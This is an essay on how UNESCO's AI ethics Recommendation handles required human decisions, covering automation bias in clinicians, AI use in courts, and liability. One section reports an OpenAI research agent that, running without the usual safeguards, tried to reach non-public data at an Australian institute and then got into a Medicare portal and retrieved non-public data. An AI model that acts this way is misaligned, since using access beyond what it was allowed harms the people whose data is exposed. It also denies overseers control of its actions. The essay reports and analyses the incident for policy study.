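A law can cover the same subject as the Recommendation without having resulted from it. Of the German laws in the table above, only the AI Act is later than the Recommendation, and the European Commission had proposed it seven months before UNESCO's members adopted their text. Germany's report also mentions the Stock Exchange Act, which has used the term "computer algorithm" since 2007. Germany did not claim that the Recommendation had produced any of these laws. Its officials listed them because UNESCO had asked what rules exist.

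In Germany's answers, the clearest influence of the Recommendation is on development work abroad. Germany's development ministry based its Responsible AI Assessment on the Recommendation and worked on it with experts from sub-Saharan Africa, Asia and the Pacific. It tested the method in six of the seven partner countries of its FAIR Forward programme, which include Ghana, India and Kenya. The assessment covers an AI project from design to deployment, and the ministry has also used it to train local developers. At home, Germany had used neither of UNESCO's own tools, and it answered "No" when UNESCO asked whether it would like to.

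Directly after UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in 2021, the German Commission for UNESCO commissioned the legal scholar Matthias Kettemann, of the University of Innsbruck, to examine five fields: ethical impact assessment, governance, data policy, development cooperation and gender. The study did not cover health, the field with the strictest rule on who decides. Published in 2022, it provides a useful baseline for the state of AI ethics in Germany, but it came far too early to detect an effect, and its sponsor is part of UNESCO's network.

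Other outside research addresses different questions. Natorski's 2024 article analyses how governments negotiated the text. The *Global Index on Responsible AI* compares the contents of countries' policies, and a country can score well on human oversight because it copied the EU. To isolate the Recommendation's effect, a researcher would have to find its distinctive wording in national law. The best marker would be a rule that a human must make the final determination when a decision is "irreversible or difficult to reverse", since that threshold comes from the delegations' 2021 changes to paragraph 26. Kenya's bill defines its cases by sector and Chile's by level of risk, so neither contains that threshold in the versions that lawyers have described.

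UNESCO's deputy director-general, Åsa Regnér, said at the opening of the Riyadh forum that governance "struggles to keep pace" with AI, according to Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026). The Saudi co-host, Abdullah Alghamdi, wanted countries to share common principles and adapt their policies to national priorities and cultures. But the more governments adapt a principle, the less a common form can reveal about it in the next round of reporting, unless UNESCO asks directly which decisions the law reserves for a human being.

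## Whether a required human decision works in hospitals, courts and AI agents

A law that reserves a decision for a human protects people only if that human can recognise a machine's mistake and has the power to correct it. In experiments, doctors often miss these mistakes. Judges have more power to correct them, but most people in the justice system who told UNESCO they used AI had no training in it. When an AI agent got into an Australian government portal in June 2026, there was apparently no human decision to examine.

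### How doctors respond to wrong advice

Researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians. The clearest measurement comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms (breast X-rays) on a standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating that they believed was from a new AI product, but the researchers had simulated it. The first ten of these ratings were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

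| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

When the advice was wrong, even the very experienced radiologists misread more than half of the mammograms. The radiologists probably followed the wrong suggestions a little less often than these figures imply. They also misread about a fifth of the mammograms when the suggestion was correct, so some of their errors after wrong advice must have been their own.

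The three groups were almost equally accurate when the suggestion was right, but their accuracy differed widely when it was wrong. A hospital that looked only at its radiologists' everyday accuracy with a good tool would therefore learn little about which of them could catch the tool's errors.

*Augmentation or erosion?* rates the study's internal validity as strong but warns against applying the figures directly to practice, because the radiologists were not using a real tool. The simulated tool was also wrong in 30 percent of the later cases, and a hospital would be unlikely to buy one with that error rate. The result is not necessarily too pessimistic, though, because people who see an error every third or fourth case have more reason to be on their guard than people who see one a week.

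*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, an article on medical education, describes a second experiment, which compared simulated diagnoses by 223 health professionals with and without AI advice. Correct advice raised the probability of an accurate decision tenfold (presumably the odds, since a tenfold rise in probability would mean that the professionals were nearly always wrong without help). Wrong advice made them significantly less accurate than they were alone, so it must have misled some who could have reached the right answer themselves.

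According to the article, junior trainees and non-specialists also agree more often with wrong output, and people defer more when the output is harder to check. Explanations do not reliably help, and they occasionally make users trust a wrong recommendation more. This is awkward for UNESCO's Recommendation, which emphasizes explainability, because an explanation that helps a patient challenge a decision may also persuade the doctor not to question it.

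Large language models, the technology behind chatbots, may worsen the problem because they write fluently and sound sure of themselves. *Augmentation or erosion?* calls this plausible but found no study that had tested it directly. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a 2025 study, lists of possible diagnoses from a model significantly improved the work of less experienced physicians but did not help specialists. When the model's output was biased, much of the improvement disappeared, and further analysis did not restore it. The doctors who benefit most from the advice therefore also depend most on its being right, which makes junior doctors the weakest choice for checking the program.

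Doctors also appear to make the opposite mistake, leaving good AI advice unused. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a 2026 randomized simulation, cites an earlier trial in which access to the language model GPT-4 did not significantly improve physicians' diagnostic reasoning, although the model performed well by itself. The newer study tested a voice-based assistant that made suggestions while the doctor was still questioning the patient. Such suggestions may influence which questions the doctor asks, and so steer her even if she makes the final decision.

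The experiments bear only on whether a human decision at the end of the process will catch the machine's mistakes. They do not show that doctors are better off without AI. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, a 2026 radiology study, cites an estimate that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable more than half a million people a year in the United States, and most of those errors cannot be blamed on AI advice.

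### Two hundred rankings in four hours

Suppose a hospital buys a program that gives every newly referred patient a priority ranking, from "see today" to "routine". One clinician reviews 200 rankings in a four-hour session, so she has 72 seconds for each. The program gets 5 percent of the rankings wrong, or 10. She catches 30 percent of these errors, or 3, and signs off on the other 7.

The 30 percent is an assumption, but a moderate one. If she did as well as the very experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment, she would miss 5 or 6 errors, and about 8 if she did only as well as the inexperienced ones. The errors she has to catch are also easy to miss. *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists* distinguishes between errors of commission, where a clinician follows wrong advice despite contrary information, and errors of omission, where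 she fails to act because the system did not prompt her. If the program ranks an urgent patient as routine, no alarm prompts her to look for him among the many routine cases.

On paper, the hospital has complied with UNESCO's text. A human made the final decision about each patient, as paragraph 123(e) requires for diagnosis and treatment. This was also a final human determination in the sense of paragraph 26, and the hospital did not cede the decision to the program. The hospital can name the person responsible, and its records contain 200 signatures and three corrections. An inspector might well take the corrections as proof that the clinician was paying attention.

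The corrections prove very little, because a perfect reviewer working with a program that errs in 1.5 percent of cases would also approve 197 rankings and change 3. The hospital can distinguish the two situations only if it learns the program's error rate in some other way. It could ask a second clinician to rank a sample of patients without seeing the program's output, or add a few rankings it knows are wrong to the session and count how many she finds.

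Her review improves the list from 190 correct rankings to 193, or from 95 to 96.5 percent, a worthwhile gain, particularly for the three patients. But this assumes that she never changes a correct ranking to a wrong one. If she did so four times in a session, in about 2 percent of the correct cases, her review would make the list worse. People do not always recognise good advice, as the GPT-4 trial illustrates.

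The hospital could give her half as many cases, but it would then need another four-hour session. It could also have her rank each patient before she sees the program's ranking, and then look again only at the cases where the two differ. She would then form her own view first, which automation bias makes harder, although 72 seconds would hardly be enough time. The hospital can test which arrangement catches the most errors, and it should not assume that doubling her time doubles the number she catches.

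A government that wanted to require such tests could cite two provisions of the Recommendation. Under paragraph 52, states and businesses should monitor the "AI actors involved in the process" as well as the algorithms and the data. End-users count as AI actors, so this covers the clinician's performance too, though a government would need to make sure that hospitals used the results to set workloads and not to discipline her. Under paragraph 122, states should regulate AI in health so that it is safe, effective and "scientifically and medically proven". A regulator could reasonably demand that proof for the program and its reviewer together, at the pace they will work in practice. Both provisions are voluntary, and neither is part of the rules on human decisions, so a ministry that read only those rules would probably require a signature but no tests.

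### Paragraph 63 and the courts

Paragraph 63 of the Recommendation says states should strengthen the judiciary's capacity to decide matters related to AI, such as a claim by one of the seven patients, and to use AI systems in its own deliberations. It also calls for human oversight and safeguards, including judicial independence, whenever the judiciary uses AI, so the safeguards should cover registries and clerks as well as judges.

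Software can threaten judicial independence, a problem that hospitals do not have to the same degree. If a justice ministry buys one program for every court in the country, whoever configures it can influence thousands of judgments without instructing any judge. The average sentence could shift even if every judge feels entirely free to disagree with the program.

The paragraph does not specify what a judge should do with a program's output. UNESCO gives separate advice on this in its *Guidelines for the use of AI systems in courts and tribunals*, dated 3 December 2025, which it issued after an open consultation on a draft. According to Practice Source's *UNESCO Launches Open Consultation on New Guidelines for AI Use*, a survey of judicial operators had found a significant lack of institutional guidance and training, and the Recommendation shaped the draft.

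The final guidelines contain 15 principles, including transparency, security, auditability and human oversight, according to the law firm OlarteMoure's *Unesco sets the global standard for AI use in the judiciary*. They also include recommendations for judicial institutions and individual judges. The main demand on judges is that AI should support their judgment, not replace it. CADE Project's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* describes a similar aim of increasing efficiency and improving access to justice without undermining human judgment, fairness or fundamental rights.

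This presumably means a judge may use a program to find precedents or prepare a draft but has to reach the decision herself. Auditability would also require that someone can later establish what the program contributed. The guidelines are advice from UNESCO and were not adopted by its General Conference, so states have no duty under UNESCO's constitution to report on them as they do on the Recommendation. OlarteMoure expects them to serve as a benchmark and a foundation for national rules.

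Supporting a judge's decision is harder to separate from replacing it than it sounds. Marval's *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts* lists case management, searching and classifying documents, translation, transcribing hearings and help with drafting as tasks for AI. None of these tasks involves deciding a case. But if a program summarises a 300-page file and leaves out the witness who contradicts the police, the judge may write the whole judgment herself without learning that the evidence conflicts. Practice Source, in an explainer on the final text, points out that judicial decisions affect people's liberty, property, family life and reputation, so paragraph 26 covers many of them.

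OlarteMoure also reports that, in UNESCO's survey, 44 percent of the judicial operators who replied already used AI tools and 9 percent had received training. Even if everyone with training was also a user, about four in five users had none. The respondents probably include prosecutors and court staff as well as judges, and they may not represent courts in general. UNESCO carried out the survey before drafting the guidelines, so training may have improved since. Still, paragraph 63 begins with the judiciary's capacity, and this evidence suggests that states had done little to build it in the first two or three years after adopting the Recommendation.

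Larger caseloads can also reduce the time judges have to deliberate. Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* reports that AI-assisted tools in Argentina have increased case processing by nearly 300 percent, to nearly four times the previous number of cases. Some of that gain must come from routine work that never needed a judge's attention. But if a judge who used to have 40 minutes for each case now handles four times as many in the same hours, she has 10 minutes for each. Any of the other 30 minutes that the program did not save her in clerical work came out of her deliberation. A court that reports the increase in cases processed ought to publish the time judges have for each case as well. The same article cites a misuse of AI in the UK High Court as a sign that standards are necessary.

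A judge still has advantages over the clinician with 200 rankings. Nobody can order the judge to agree with a program. The parties' lawyers have every reason to look for mistakes, she has to give reasons, and a higher court can overturn her. These safeguards, which long predate AI, make the human decision that paragraph 26 calls for more credible in court than in a benefits office.

Written reasons are the safeguard most at risk from drafting tools. They normally show that a judge has thought a case through, because it is hard to write a coherent justification for a result one has not considered. A language model can write a justification for either result in seconds. If the same program suggests the outcome and drafts the reasons, the appeal court will read a coherent argument and be unable to tell from it whether anyone weighed the case. A judge could guard against this by writing down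 her provisional view before opening the draft, just as a clinician can rank a patient before seeing the software's ranking.

### An AI agent in the Medicare portal

Hospitals and courts at least have a moment when a person signs. An AI agent is a program that carries out a task in steps it chooses itself, such as searching websites and opening files. In June 2026 OpenAI was using an agent internally to research a question about medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next, using emails and messages that the Australian government tabled in parliament. The agent lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. It first tried and failed to reach non-public data at an Australian institute. It then got into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's universal health insurance programme, and retrieved both public and non-public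 data.

OpenAI said that its review found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records, and that its models "took actions we did not intend", according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the incident minor in terms of personal privacy but unacceptable.

Attributing responsibility was fairly simple. White reports in *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* that OpenAI acknowledged the agent was its own, and that its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to members of the Australian parliament. An existing legal entity could answer for the system, as paragraph 35 of the Recommendation asks.

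But this took a long time and depended entirely on OpenAI. The agent entered the portal on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after reviewing "billions of agent evaluation and training runs". On 10 September, 83 days after the event, OpenAI emailed an inbox that Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, keeps for tip-offs from the public. Agency staff noticed the email the next day, and the news reached the prime minister's office about a week later. The agency had not detected the intrusion itself, so if OpenAI had not reviewed its runs or sent the email, Australia might have had a breach it could not attribute to anyone.

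It is much less clear whether any human decided to cede this control. Under paragraph 36, "the decision to cede control in limited contexts remains that of humans". Someone at OpenAI chose to run an agent on a research question, and someone chose to run it without the usual safeguards, but according to OpenAI, nobody decided that it should enter files closed to the public.

The phrase "limited contexts" in paragraph 36 is more sensibly read as a condition on the system and its surroundings as well as on the wording of the task. One could argue that the first decision covers everything the agent went on to do, since whoever starts an agent accepts that it will choose its own steps. But then any instruction would count as a decision to cede control of whatever followed, and paragraph 36 would be very easy to satisfy. OpenAI gave the agent a narrow question but broad abilities, so it ceded far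 more control than the task needed, without anyone deciding to.

The Recommendation does not require a person to approve every run, which would be impossible for a billion runs. At the clinician's pace of 72 seconds each, the job would take 20 million hours, or some 11,000 years of full-time work. But OpenAI could still restrict what an agent could reach, or have it stop and ask before trying to get past a barrier, without a person watching each run. The failed attempt at the first institute would have been a natural point for such a stop.

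Paragraph 26 gives little help here, because its threshold depends on how people understand a decision, and nobody understood the agent's step when it took it. Disclosing a stranger's medical history is about as hard to reverse as any decision can be. But the agent's operators could have known that the portal held such histories only by checking beforehand, and they did not expect the agent to go there. The threshold works for decisions that an organisation plans to automate, but it fits badly with decisions that an agent comes upon by itself.

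Under paragraph 55, states should ensure that harms caused through AI systems are investigated and redressed, with strong enforcement mechanisms. Australia investigated, and on 10 November its government accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review, including time-bound mandatory reporting of AI safety incidents, according to *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), a report on Bot Mutiny, a website that tracks AI agent incidents. The government did not publish the review's findings. Albanese also announced a regulator that could impose significant penalties, and the government plans to introduce legislation in 2027.

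OpenAI will face no criminal penalty for the incident. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a story compiled partly by AI, states that the agent broke no current law, but its evidence does not show this. The federal police told a parliamentary inquiry that they had not begun an investigation because nobody had formally reported a crime, which leaves open whether a crime occurred.

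### Responsibility without control

A company was responsible for something no human had decided in the Medicare case, while a human in the invented hospital was responsible for decisions she had barely made. If responsibility can be attributed in both cases, it is unclear how useful attribution is.

The best reply is that attribution ensures that an injured person has someone to claim from and gives the party that will have to pay a reason to be careful. It was never supposed to prevent every error. The seven patients need compensation whether or not anyone intended their wrong rankings. Likewise, Australia can have a grievance against OpenAI even if OpenAI did not intend the intrusion. If responsibility required a conscious decision in each case, a company could escape it by automating more, an excuse that paragraph 36 rules out.

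Deterrence works only on those who can change the outcome, such as a developer, which can restrict its agents, or a hospital, which can change the workload. If the clinician lost her licence over the seven errors, the next clinician would still have 72 seconds per patient. Blaming her would also protect the hospital and the supplier, because investigators who find an individual negligent need not examine the roster or the software. The study on psychologists describes automation bias as an inappropriate transfer of responsibility from clinical judgment to algorithms. In the hospital's case, the clinician remained liable even though the judgment had moved to the program.

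Paragraph 42 ought to prevent this, because it makes each AI actor answerable according to its role in the AI system's life cycle. But the hospital's paperwork describes the clinician's role as making the final decision, so a court that took the paperwork at face value would find that she bears the largest share of responsibility. The paragraph works better if "role" means the power each actor actually had. The supplier would then answer for the error rate, the hospital for the pace, and the clinician for the cases in which something in the file should have made her stop.

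She should keep that last share of the blame. If reviewers could never be at fault, they would have less reason to look at the files, and a patient whose chart plainly contradicted the ranking deserves a better explanation than that everyone was busy. She can fairly be blamed for errors of commission if she had time to read the contradictory information, but the hospital is mostly responsible for errors of omission in a session of 200 cases.

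The Australian proposals would hold companies responsible, and perhaps the people who run them. One recommendation is that departments explore a "failure to prevent" offence, which would apply where a company's model engages in harmful conduct and the company "fails to take reasonable steps to prevent that harm". Nobody would need to prove that a person chose the harm. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher whom Bot Mutiny quotes from the Guardian, wants the people in charge of AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough". These people would have real control over budgets and safeguards, so the objection about the clinician applies to them much less, although executives can also be held to account for teams that misled them.

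Heavier liability gives companies that expect prosecution a reason not to search hard for breaches by their agents. In the Medicare case, the Australian government learned of the intrusion because OpenAI went through its own records and wrote to the agency. At a hearing in October, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they would welcome laws requiring them to report breaches by their agents, and acknowledged that notification was at their discretion, as Jose reports in *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*. The review seems to have taken this problem into account, since it also recommended exploring protections for developers that promptly disclose incidents and near misses.

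Much will depend on what counts as a reasonable step. A developer might employ people to approve whatever its agents propose, give them about a minute for each request, and present the signatures in court. If the court accepted the signatures as proof of reasonable steps, the developer would benefit from the same arrangement that let seven patients through, and it would blame the approvers first.
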